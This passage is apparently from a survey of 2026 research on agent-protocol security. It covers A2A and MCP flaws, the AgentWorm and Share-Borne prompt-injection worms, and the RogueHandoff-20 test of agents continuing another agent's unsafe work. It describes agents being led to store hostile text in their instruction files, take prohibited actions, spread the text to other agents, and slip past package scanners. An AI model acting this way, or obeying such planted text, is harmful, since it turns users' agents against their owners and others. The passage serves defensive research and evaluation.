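*Identity Propagation Context for Multi-Hop Delegation in OAuth 2.0 Environments* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a short-lived record that systems at each trust boundary verify and re-sign before passing it on. The record can limit the length of the delegation chain, and revoking one step can cancel those that follow.

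These are early drafts, not adopted standards. The June version by Liu and colleagues expires on 8 December 2026, and Sharma labels his draft experimental. Both designs need cooperation along the whole chain. The haulier can protect its contexts alone, but if B's software does not support delegation tokens, the record breaks at B. Some companies may not want to cooperate, because a full record could show the furniture maker which broker its haulier uses.

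A delegation token also can't stop prompt injection, because a harmful order can travel down the chain with a perfectly valid token.

### The maintainers' response

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about the two flaws they considered most severe, context injection and identity loss, and suggested repairs. They say they are working with the project's technical steering committee to address both in the specification. The paper does not mention private reports of the other nine flaws, and the team has published its attack traces.

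The paper doesn't report any change to the specification, and version 1.0 still appears to be current. A developer guide hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation treated it as current in September 2026, and the connector described in MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still targeted version 1.0.0 on 2 November. An unchanged version number doesn't rule out smaller fixes, because agents ignore patch numbers when they agree on a version, so the maintainers could clarify a rule within 1.0. But a new mandatory identity field would probably need a new version, and three months is a short time for a standards body to agree on such a change, so at least the identity gap is likely to remain.

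### Twelve risks in four protocols

In February 2026, Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agents that use Agora negotiate how they will communicate, then share the resulting rules as documents. ANP gives each agent an identifier tied to a cryptographic key, so another agent can't simply copy its name.

The paper rates each protocol on twelve risks:

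- When an agent or tool joins: weak identity checks, unprotected registration files, names that others can copy, and no basic security policy.
- While it runs: no proof of who provides a tool, too much data sharing, excessive permissions, and no limits on the number of requests.
- When its owner updates it: old credentials that still work, a return to vulnerable versions, unverified updates, and uncontrolled changes in the components it depends on.

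The researchers scored each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two, counting a product of 6 or 9 as high risk. MCP and Agora generally scored worst, A2A was in the middle and ANP usually scored best, though no protocol was low on every risk. The researchers state that the scores are based on the protocols' design and expert judgement, not on incidents. A one-point disagreement can change a rating, because a likelihood and impact of 2 each make a medium risk (4), while raising either to 3 makes it high (6).

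Some of the judgements also look doubtful. Anbiaee and colleagues write that MCP agents share the whole context with tools, but under MCP's architecture the full conversation is supposed to stay with the host. They also describe A2A's cards as unsigned, but version 1.0, released a month later, lets owners sign them.

Their experiment on MCP gives more definite evidence. They connected a payment assistant to a legitimate server and an attacker's server, each offering a tool with the same name. The assistant made 100 calls in each condition.

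| How the client chose | Condition | Wrong provider, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First tool with the right name | Legitimate server listed first | 0 |
| First tool with the right name | Attacker listed first | 100 |
| Best match to the task | Legitimate description looked more trustworthy | 0 |
| Best match to the task | Attacker's description looked more trustworthy | 100 |
| Best match, with a random choice if tied | Attacker copied the description exactly | 52 |

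A version of the first rule that took its order from file names in a registry also gave 0 or 100. Repeating these trials added little because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. The 52 is close to the 50 expected from coin tosses. The experiment shows that MCP allows a client to call the wrong provider, but not how often commercial products do so, because the researchers wrote the client and its rules. The attacker also needs to get a server onto the client's list first. A client could avoid accidental mix-ups by identifying each tool by both server and name, although the model might still choose an attacker's tool because of its persuasive description.

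### CORAL, ACP and A2A

In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) compared A2A with CORAL, which includes blockchain payments, and ACP, the IBM protocol that had merged into A2A a few months earlier. They considered 14 weaknesses and gave each protocol one point for each confirmed weakness and half a point for each partial one. CORAL scored 7, ACP 9 and A2A 12, so A2A looked the least secure.

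These scores are not comparable, because the researchers gathered different evidence for each protocol. They attacked CORAL's official server, but for ACP they built a simulation and left its signature checks incomplete to imitate careless deployments. They didn't test A2A and relied on earlier papers. In their detailed results, they label seven of CORAL's weaknesses "theoretical" but count all twelve of A2A's untested weaknesses as confirmed. CORAL's score would be at least 11 if its theoretical weaknesses also counted in full.

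In all 50 trials, an attacker who knew a session's identifier could connect to the CORAL server with the wrong secret key. The server also accepted an agent name the attacker had made up, and it set no limit on new sessions. But it rejected every forged or replayed message, and data from one session never appeared in another. Louck and colleagues attribute the failures to this server's code and not necessarily to CORAL's design. A2ABreak could not have found such errors, because it assumes that developers implement the protocol correctly.

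The ACP simulation shows what can happen when a safeguard is optional. With only partial signature checks, altered and repeated messages got through, and the attacker obtained fictitious passport numbers. Louck and colleagues recommend requiring a signature on every message. This would stop tampering between agents but would not fix the flaws that A2ABreak found, which remain when every safeguard is on.

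### Where the analyses disagree

Anbiaee and colleagues rate MCP as riskier than A2A, mainly because they think its identity checks are weaker. Lotfi and colleagues say A2A has a substantially broader attack surface than earlier ways of connecting agents, because A2A agents are independent and their work is hidden. Both could be right about different deployments. A company that installs strangers' MCP servers but uses A2A only with two long-standing suppliers probably faces more danger from MCP.

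The two analyses also differ on how far damage can spread. Anbiaee and colleagues repeatedly give A2A a lower score because, they argue, OAuth confines the damage from a bad agent or a stolen token. The chain from the manager to C is a counterexample, since B obtains a useful credential even though every login is valid. OAuth can confine the damage if the token is narrowly scoped and short-lived, but A2A does not ensure that it is. The analysis by Lotfi and colleagues is more convincing here because it follows specific messages through the chain.

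Louck and colleagues mark denial of service as "not applicable" to A2A because the protocol has no central registry to flood, but this is true only of attacks on a registry. Anbiaee and colleagues think attackers could flood A2A agents with messages, and A2ABreak found that tasks can wait forever or be delegated in a circle.

Louck and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the industry was phasing out both A2A and ACP. They were wrong about A2A, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026.

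### Possible attacks and actual ones

None of these analyses measured how often attacks happen. Louck and colleagues say that this was not their aim, and Lotfi and colleagues leave reproducing their findings on running agents to future work. The A2A specification shows that every correct implementation will have the context flaw unless its developer adds a protection that the rules don't require. Researchers can't learn from it how many companies lack that protection or how many attackers are trying to exploit the flaw. For example, if 1,000 companies run A2A agents and 900 of them already tie each context to a login, the flaw threatens only the other 100, and perhaps nobody is attacking them.

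Because A2A is open, Lotfi and colleagues could analyse version 1.0 within six months, working only from the public specification and spending about $41 per run. A comparable analysis of OAuth 2.0 took far longer to appear, and nobody could have studied TETRA's secret ciphers this way.

Attackers can read the same text, and Lotfi and colleagues have published A2ABreak's code and prompts. A precision of 73.3% is enough for an attacker, who can try each candidate and discard those that fail. Attackers may also have found the context flaw already, since amit-raut and A2ABreak both found it within the same year.

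Defenders need much longer than attackers to use what they learn. They must agree on new rules and update the six official A2A developer kits listed by the Agentic AI Foundation, and then companies have to install the new versions. However, the maintainers can run an analysis like A2ABreak on their drafts before anyone depends on them, which gives them an advantage over attackers.

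## Experiments on how a compromised agent spreads to others

Researchers have to run agents to find out how often attacks on them succeed. For an attack to spread as the admission claim describes, an agent must accept a stranger's instruction, keep it after the conversation ends, and pass it to another agent that does the same. Agents have done all of this many times in laboratories, but the success rate varies greatly with the model, the route and the agent's settings.

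### Early demonstrations

The first experiments used simple simulated systems. Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm, attacked assistants that write email. These assistants look up old messages when drafting new ones, so a hostile email in the store could copy itself into the draft. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker never gained lasting control of the assistant, and that the attack ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the hostile email.

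The Prompt Infection attack (Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, 2024) spread through messages between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the same danger between companies, where the recipient can't see or control the path an instruction took to reach it. The Agent Smith attack used an image instead of text. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated populations of agents that could process images, an image placed in one agent's memory spread as the agents interacted in pairs.

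### AgentWorm

The most thorough experiment so far used OpenClaw, an open source personal agent that reads messages from chat services and can run commands on its owner's computer. The project counted more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. OpenClaw keeps the owner's standing instructions in text files, which it loads at the start of every session and can edit. If a stranger persuades the agent to add a line, it will treat that line as the owner's order from then on.

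Zhang and colleagues built a worm that exploits this and released it among unmodified OpenClaw agents on a private network. An infected agent adds the worm's text to its instruction file, carries out a harmful action when it restarts, and passes the text on to other agents in shared chats. The team tested whether the next agent could be infected by reading a web page, installing a skill package or copying the text from a message. They also tested three harmful actions: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further commands from the attacker.

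The experiment ran 2,250 trials across five models, with 50 trials of each combination. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stored the text, carried out the harmful action and passed the text on. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials.

| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
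| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skill packages were the most reliable way to spread the compromise overall. GLM-5 and Nemotron resisted most direct messages but were compromised by about nine in ten hostile packages, probably because following a package's setup instructions is a normal part of installing it. Anyone could publish a package on OpenClaw's marketplace, which scanned for malware automatically but did not require a person to review the code. Attackers have also published malicious packages outside the laboratory. Prior approval could plausibly help with packages, since a reviewer can examine one before anyone installs it, but nobody can review every chat message this way.

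Repeated attempts also made infection more likely. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each victim, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. Kimi-K2.5 was infected on the first attempt in 22% of trials and within three attempts in 40%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 54% and 78%. A model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so an agent that refuses once may agree when asked again.

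In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the worm's success rate varied with the harmful action for at least one model, although they say that success did not depend on the action. When the worm spread by direct message, it succeeded against GLM-5 in 62% of trials if the action was to collect information, but in only 16% if the action was to fetch orders from the attacker.

In a further 90 trials, no agent removed the worm's text from its instruction file, even after five restarts. The team also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. The chains averaged 4.8 hops through skill packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. A package or web page stays the same at every hop, but an agent sending a direct message has to write the text out again, and the wording became vaguer and less commanding along the chain. At the measured rates of 96% per hop for packages and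 74% for direct messages, the chance of five successful hops in a row is about 82% for packages and 22% for messages. These chains probably ran on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the easiest of the five to infect, so chains among other models may well be shorter.

The researchers then adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately written program with a similar design. The worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials through skill packages, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans packages for suspicious patterns, and its scanner blocked the original versions every time but passed all the versions the researchers had rewritten. They couldn't test the web route because Hermes blocks addresses on private networks, where their test page was, so the experiment provides little evidence about hostile pages on the public web.

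According to the monoculture argument, using different programs should slow a worm down. Hermes did slow this worm, and the researchers had to adapt it by hand. But *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a tool that reads an agent platform's source code and finds where text from files can enter the model's prompt. Such a tool would make it easier to attack several platforms, although developers could use it too.

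### Warnings, command limits and sandboxes

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on four of the models, leaving out Nemotron. The worm's success rate on these four was 65% without any defence.

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the agent's instructions. General advice to be careful cut the attack success rate to 55%, telling the agent to treat outside content as data cut it to 53%, and an explicit rule against changing its own instruction files cut it to 37%. Even with the strictest warning, half of the attacks through skill packages succeeded. The agent read the warning and the worm's text in the same file and often followed the worm's text, which was more specific.

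The other two defences don't depend on the model's judgement. One limits the commands an agent may run, and the second runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and deletes whatever they wrote once the session ends.

| What the agent did | No added defence | Command limits | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the worm's text | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Carried out the harmful action | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

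Command limits stopped the harmful action but hardly affected the spread, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool that the limits don't cover. The owner of such an agent would see nothing wrong while it infected others. If the owner later relaxed the limits, the harmful action could run as well.

The sandbox stopped everything, but this result follows almost directly from its design, because it discards changes to an agent's instruction file. Each turn also ran as its own session, so the test does not rule out that an agent in one long session could pass on hostile text before the session ends.

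Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file that GitHub's public search returned and were able to read 82 of them. None enabled the sandbox, and only three limited commands, although 51 required a login to reach the agent. A login doesn't help against this worm, because the hostile text arrives in a chat that the agent already takes part in.

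These 82 files are not a random sample. Many were templates or backups, and only 14 came from active deployments. None of those 14 used a sandbox, but even in a random sample, that would be consistent with up to about 19% of owners using one. Careful owners may also be less likely to publish their settings. Still, the result fits the history of email and routing, where many people left optional protections off. The researchers recommend turning the sandbox on by default.

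### The epidemic model

Zhang and colleagues used a standard model of infectious disease to estimate how the worm could spread among 40,000 agents. In each cycle of the model, an infected agent contacts k others and infects each healthy one with probability s, the success rate. Owners clean up a share g of the infected agents per cycle, but a cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

At the start almost everyone is healthy, so one infected agent becomes 1 + ks infected agents after a cycle. As a continuous growth rate, this is

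b = ln(1 + ks).

Cleanup leaves a share 1 − g of the infected agents after a cycle, which corresponds to a removal rate of

c = −ln(1 − g).

As the worm spreads, more of its contacts are with agents that already have it. If I is the infected share, only 1 − I of the contacts can produce a new infection, so

rate of change of I = bI(1 − I) − cI.

The infected share stops changing when b(1 − I) = c, which gives a lasting share of

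I = 1 − c/b.

If c is larger than b, the worm dies out.

For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, an attack success rate of 40% and five contacts per cycle give b = ln(1 + 5 × 0.4) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If owners clean up half of the infected agents each cycle, c = −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The lasting share of infected agents is then 1 − 0.69/1.10, or 37%.

| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Cleanup per cycle | Lasting infected share |
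|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | None |

By the researchers' own formula, frequent cleanup can prevent a widespread infection by itself, contrary to their conclusion. The worm dies out whenever the cleanup share exceeds ks/(1 + ks), which is two-thirds for Kimi-K2.5 and 81% for Minimax-M2.5. Whether owners could clean up that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts, and the model has no set cycle length. Cleaning up two-thirds a week might be manageable with automatic scanning, but two-thirds an hour would be much harder.

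### Testing the assumptions

In the model, every agent is equally likely to meet every other, but real agents mostly meet the same few. An agent that belongs to a single chat group of six can infect the five others, and the infection then spreads further only if one of those five also belongs to another group.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that never talk to each other and share only the files that their users exchange. In simulations with 30 assistants, 53% of the infected ones infected no others, and the busiest fifth caused 69% of all transmissions. Assistants infected early on each infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, while AgentWorm's model puts the initial figure between 2.0 and 4.2 per cycle. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, whereas the simple model predicts exponential growth at first. Because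 the spread is so uneven, defenders could prevent many infections by checking the most widely shared files.

The success rate is also questionable because it comes from an isolated testbed, with no other conversation to distract the agents and nobody watching. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates on real networks. They also allowed three attempts on each victim. The model applies their rate to all five contacts in every cycle, but an agent may not get three attempts in each of five short conversations.

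On the other hand, the rate is too low in one respect. It requires the harmful action to work, but an agent can spread the worm without carrying out the action. Kimi-K2.5 did both in 40% of trials but passed the text on in 55%. These choices change the forecast considerably, even if contacts stay at five and cleanup at 50%:

| Success rate used for Kimi-K2.5 | Lasting infected share |
|---|---|
| First attempt only (22%) | 7% |
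| Published rate (40%) | 37% |
| Any trial in which the agent passed the text on (55%) | 48% |

Agents with command limits still passed the text on in 70% of trials, which gives a lasting share of 54%. The formula would predict no spread if it used the published success rate, which command limits reduce to zero.

The model also leaves out some likely responses to an outbreak. An owner who finds a worm would probably change the agent's settings to make reinfection harder. The marketplace could delete the hostile package, or a web host could take down the hostile page, and either would cut off one route of infection for every agent at once. For all these reasons, the model is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how many of the 40,000 agents a real worm would infect.

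### Inheriting an unsafe task

AgentWorm's text was hostile from the start, but an agent might also go wrong during ordinary work and hand the unfinished task to another agent. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built RogueHandoff-20 to test what the second agent would do.

The test has 20 tasks, such as managing a software release or handling a refund. In each, the agent can take one prohibited action or a safe alternative. The agent received either a normal version of the task, a version that directly requested the prohibited action, or a version with a work history inherited from another model. In that history, the other model had already investigated the task and was about to take the prohibited action, and the agent's only new instruction was to continue. A run counted as harmful only if the agent then carried out the action itself.

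| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A version of GPT-5.5 that ran on a third-party service and received the history in a different format showed the same pattern, with rates of 0%, 21% and 53%. An agent's good behaviour on normal tasks, or even its refusal of an openly harmful request, is therefore poor evidence of how it will handle another agent's half-finished work.

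The final step in the history seems to matter most. The researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash shortened histories in 60 further runs. It caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the history still ended with a complete, ready-to-execute action, and in none of the other 38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no harm with shortened histories, but it also didn't complete the safe alternative, so the lack of harm was not a sign of good judgement.

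The test is small. Each model attempted each task once in each version, and a result of 0 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The test also does not show unsafe behaviour spreading from agent to agent on its own. The researchers had a Qwen model, modified to refuse less, write the unsafe histories, and then placed them in the recipients' memory themselves. They did not test whether the recipients would pass the behaviour on to others.

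How agents hand over work also matters. Under A2A, the furniture maker's agent would receive a message from the haulier's agent, not that agent's whole history. An agent may trust a stranger's message less than what appears to be its own earlier work. RogueHandoff-20 is probably a better guide to teams of agents inside one company, which often share their working notes.

### Newer models

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests some of the more recent models in these experiments. Its main tests simulated groups of 3 to 12 assistants, in which one person's assistant read a file containing hostile text. The text told the assistant to remember a false belief or a harmful habit and to include the same instructions in files it wrote later. It also got the assistant to send new files through an outside service, where the attacker restored any lost wording.

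| Model | Average share of assistants infected | Runs that reached a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In the simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile files, 60–80% of the assistants became infected even when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. They had no open network to join, and received the hostile text in documents that colleagues and friends had sent for ordinary reasons. This could happen just as easily in a company that approves every agent. The result weakens the admission claim, because vetting the agents would not have stopped the spread.

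Stronger models were harder to attack. An AI system, with some human guidance, needed 4,002 test runs to find wording that made the attack spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about one attack in five was reaching a second hop. They think a longer search would have succeeded, as it did with Luna, but they have not shown this.

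Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, report more reassuring results. They studied ideas and harmful actions that agents spread by persuading each other, and followed some chains for ten hops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the hostile text was already in its instruction file, it refused and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in Claude doing well, but the team has published its code and transcripts, so outsiders can check the result.

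A short warning about self-spreading ideas protected agents almost completely in this study, and some of the warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the text. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, where 37% of attacks still got through the strictest warning. The difference may lie in the attacks. A mind virus contains an open request to adopt an idea and pass it on, which is what the warning describes. AgentWorm's text looks like routine setup, and its skill packages don't depend on persuasion in conversation. The studies also used different models. A warning that stops persuasive messages may therefore not stop a hostile package.

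The studies agree more closely on where the danger lies. In *Mind Viruses*, agents that stored the text in an automatically loaded instruction file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. Making that file read-only might therefore give much of the sandbox's protection with fewer drawbacks, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Attacks were much harder to spread on a simulated social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents trusted public posts less than direct messages, and that unrelated posts distracted them. Their usual method produced no text that kept spreading. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only after adding a conventional malicious program that rewrote the victim's instruction file.

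OpenAI found self-copying attacks on its own models without setting out to build a worm. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company disclosed them on 25 September 2026. GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models against prompt injection, had produced text that agents copied into their own emails and files. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026), OpenAI found these attacks in June while training GPT-5.6, and the vulnerable agents in its examples used GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated environments and now trains its models to resist self-copying text. This should help, but GPT-5.6 Luna's infection rates show that resistance is still far from complete.

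None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in December 2026, and they generally used the same model for every agent in a group. In *Mind Viruses*, text that spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A few resistant agents in the right places might therefore stop much of the spread, but researchers would have to test groups that mix models to find out.

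### What defences cost

An agent that ignored every message would be safe from all these attacks but unable to cooperate with other agents. Pierre Peigné and colleagues called this trade-off the "multi-agent security tax" in a 2025 paper. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper found that defences which reduce the spread of malicious instructions can also impair cooperation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the same trade-off for stronger monitoring and control, which reduce harmful behaviour but make agents slower and less effective.

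Suppose the furniture maker's agent receives 1,000 honest requests for every hostile one, and a filter stops 90% of hostile requests but also refuses 5% of honest ones. On average, the filter refuses 50 honest requests for every 0.9 hostile ones it stops. If each honest request refused costs €20 in staff time, that comes to €1,000, so the filter is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do more than about €1,100 of damage. The theft of a customer list could easily do that much, but tricking an agent into sending a silly message wouldn't.

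The experiments provide only a few figures on how much defenses interfere with normal use. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that checked whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user caught every infected memory in the test, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that looked like instructions. Zhang and colleagues found an OpenClaw owner on GitHub who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then weakened the protection. A sandbox that discards everything would also erase notes an agent is supposed to keep, unless the owner allows exceptions. The AgentWorm tests did not measure how much useful work would be lost as a result.

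Restricting where an agent can send data would block the outside service in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but a weaker form of the attack could still spread through the files themselves. The furniture maker would lose little by limiting its agent to ten hauliers it already uses. But if the agent's job is to find new hauliers, the same rule would stop it from doing that job.

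## One flaw shared by many products: the Model Context Protocol record

The worms in these experiments had to persuade a language model, but in many cases an attacker can exploit MCP's most disputed security problem just by filling in a form. In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, reported that the official MCP developer kits start whatever program is named in a configuration, and that many products let outsiders write the configuration.

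### How the flaw works

An MCP tool can run on a remote server or on the same computer as the agent. A local tool exchanges messages with the agent through its standard input and output, so the specification calls this connection "stdio". To start a local tool, a developer writes a command in a configuration, for example a command that runs the firm's stock-checking program, and the kit passes that command to the operating system.

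The kit does not check that the command starts an MCP tool. If the command deletes files instead, it still runs, and the kit then reports that no tool answered. This is harmless as long as the developer writes the command. But some products let users add their own tools on a settings page, and anyone who can reach that page can run any command on the product's computer.

OX's researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open source research agent. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they blamed a LangChain library that connects agents to MCP, then traced the code down to the official kit. They found the same design in the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits.

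OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways to exploit the flaw. LangFlow, a program for building agents, let visitors add a command without a real login. The web pages of Letta and DocsGPT offered only remote tools, but their servers still accepted requests to start local ones. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only a short list of programs, but the researchers bypassed these limits because some of the listed programs can start others. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, hostile text from a website made the agent rewrite its own configuration, and the new command then ran without a click from the user. Other coding assistants asked for at least one approval.

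### Firm counts and a loose estimate

OX reports more than 30 private disclosures. Its advisory covers 17 affected products, three of them unnamed, and lists another 13 projects that rejected OX's report. Twelve of the products have a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. OX also ran commands on six live services. Outsiders can check most of this, because the entries name products and versions and much of the code is public.

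The larger numbers are harder to interpret. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". Neither this summary nor the advisory explains how OX arrived at 200,000, and the press coverage attributes the figure to OX. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the internet-mapping company Censys that found 12,520 exposed MCP services in late April. That makes 7,000 reachable servers plausible, but a server can be reachable without having this flaw. For example, a remote stock server that never starts programs for strangers is not affected.

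OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports finding 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. This smaller figure is more informative because OX Security's advisory lists every version of LangFlow as vulnerable.

OX has a commercial interest in alarming people, and it added detection of this pattern to its own product. But there is good independent evidence for the mechanism. Other researchers had reported the same weakness in five products during 2025 and 2026, including Cursor, LibreChat and MCP's own testing tool. Cantina, another security firm, read LangChain's code and also concluded that a product that lets outsiders influence the command gives them a way to run programs. Several makers released fixes. Anthropic disputes whether this behavior counts as a flaw, but not that the code behaves this way.

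### Whose mistake is it?

OX wanted Anthropic to change the kits so that developers would list the permitted commands in advance and users could only pick from the list. As an alternative, it proposed that the kits refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer turned on an option with an alarming name. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports that OX first raised the issue in November 2025.

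Anthropic declined, and in a reply that ITPro quotes, it did not accept this as a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections, but still held developers responsible for securing their own code.

The quoted reply fits coding assistants, where a user approves the change, but not LangFlow, where the attacker needs nobody's permission. A better argument for Anthropic is that the function exists to start programs. Most programming languages have a similar function, and a website that passes a stranger's text to it is at fault.

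OX answered that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the same danger. Flowise is good evidence for this, because its developers saw the danger and their filter still failed. But it also shows that a list of allowed programs inside the official kit could fail the same way, unless the list specified the whole command and not just the program's name.

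The warning option has a problem too. The kit receives the same text whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, so the option would have to apply to every local tool. Developers would then soon copy it from sample code without thinking. LangFlow would probably have turned it on anyway, since it lets users add tools. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests a fix might break things people rely on.

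Even so, adding a warning in the code would have taken little effort, and some developers would have seen it as they wrote the risky line. The behaviour is better described as a dangerous default than a bug, but Anthropic could have made it safer.

User permission is also a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's reply implies. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a later OX test of Claude Code running an older model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a sensitive file and got it without the user being prompted again. Anthropic again replied that this was the documented behaviour.

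### What the makers did

OX's two lists give the following picture, though some makers may have released fixes since.

| Response | Products |
|---|---|
| Fixed | LiteLLM, Bisheng |
| Fixed on the maker's own website | DocsGPT, Letta |
| Added a warning | Upsonic |
| Acknowledged after 66 days, no fix listed | LangFlow |
| No fix listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |
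| Unclear | Flowise, LangBot |
| Rejected the report | MCP itself, LangChain's adapters, FastMCP, browser-use, an AWS project, NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenHands, Promptfoo, Firebase Studio |

The lists contain a few inconsistencies. The summary gives Jaaz and Bisheng the same CVE number. It also marks Bisheng as patched, but the advisory still lists every version as affected.

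Some makers rejected the report because their products run commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that sandboxing protects other users' data, but says an attacker could still use the maker's computers to mine cryptocurrency or hide the origin of other attacks.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for July 2026 lists no change to how a client starts a local tool, so the official kits seem to work as before. The project's security policy warns that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox", meaning that the kit does not protect the agent and a local tool from each other. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full and get the user's approval. It recommends a sandbox but doesn't require one. The approval rule helps someone who is installing a stranger's tool on a laptop, but it would not have helped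 LangFlow, because the attacker would have approved his own command.

### Five versions of the login rules

The maintainers have been much more willing to change MCP's login rules. Hermes MCP's *MCP Protocol Upgrade Guide* notes that these rules don't apply to stdio connections, so none of the changes affects the problem OX reported.

*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that the November 2024 launch version of the Model Context Protocol had no authorization framework and left each developer to handle logins. The project added rules based on OAuth in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

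Parecki (2025), who took part in the discussions, explained that the June 2025 version made a dedicated authorization server responsible for logging the user in and issuing access tokens, so the MCP server only has to check them. That version also requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, according to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Otherwise, a malicious tool server might obtain a token that also gave access to the furniture maker's stock server.

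In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project let servers ask for extra permissions only when a task needs them. It also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, through a description file at a web address. The July 2026 version deprecates the older method, in which a client registers separately with each authorization server. That version also stops clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another.

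That version also addresses OAuth's mix-up attack. Clients must now check the authorization server's name if the reply includes one. MCP clients are particularly exposed to this attack because they use many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. Public review had already identified both the attack and a fix. Researchers had published the attack nine years before MCP adopted OAuth, and a standard for the fix had existed since 2022, yet MCP's OAuth rules went sixteen months without it. The repair is still incomplete because authorization servers SHOULD send their name but don't have to. According to the project's own guidance, the check gives no protection when an honest server leaves the name out.

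The July redesign also removed session tracking from MCP. A server that needs to remember something now gives the client a "handle", such as a shopping basket number, which the agent sends back with later requests. Kale warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to read a handle or plant one. Under the project's guidance, developers must not let a server treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and they should tie each handle to the user who received it. Lotfi and colleagues proposed much the same fix for A2A's shared conversations.

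### How many servers lag behind

The best evidence comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues' *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). They randomly sampled 1,000 of the 31,276 eligible remote servers in MCP's official registry and contacted each on 24 October and 24 November 2026. Each time, they sent one request in the July 2026 format and one in the older format, without logging in.

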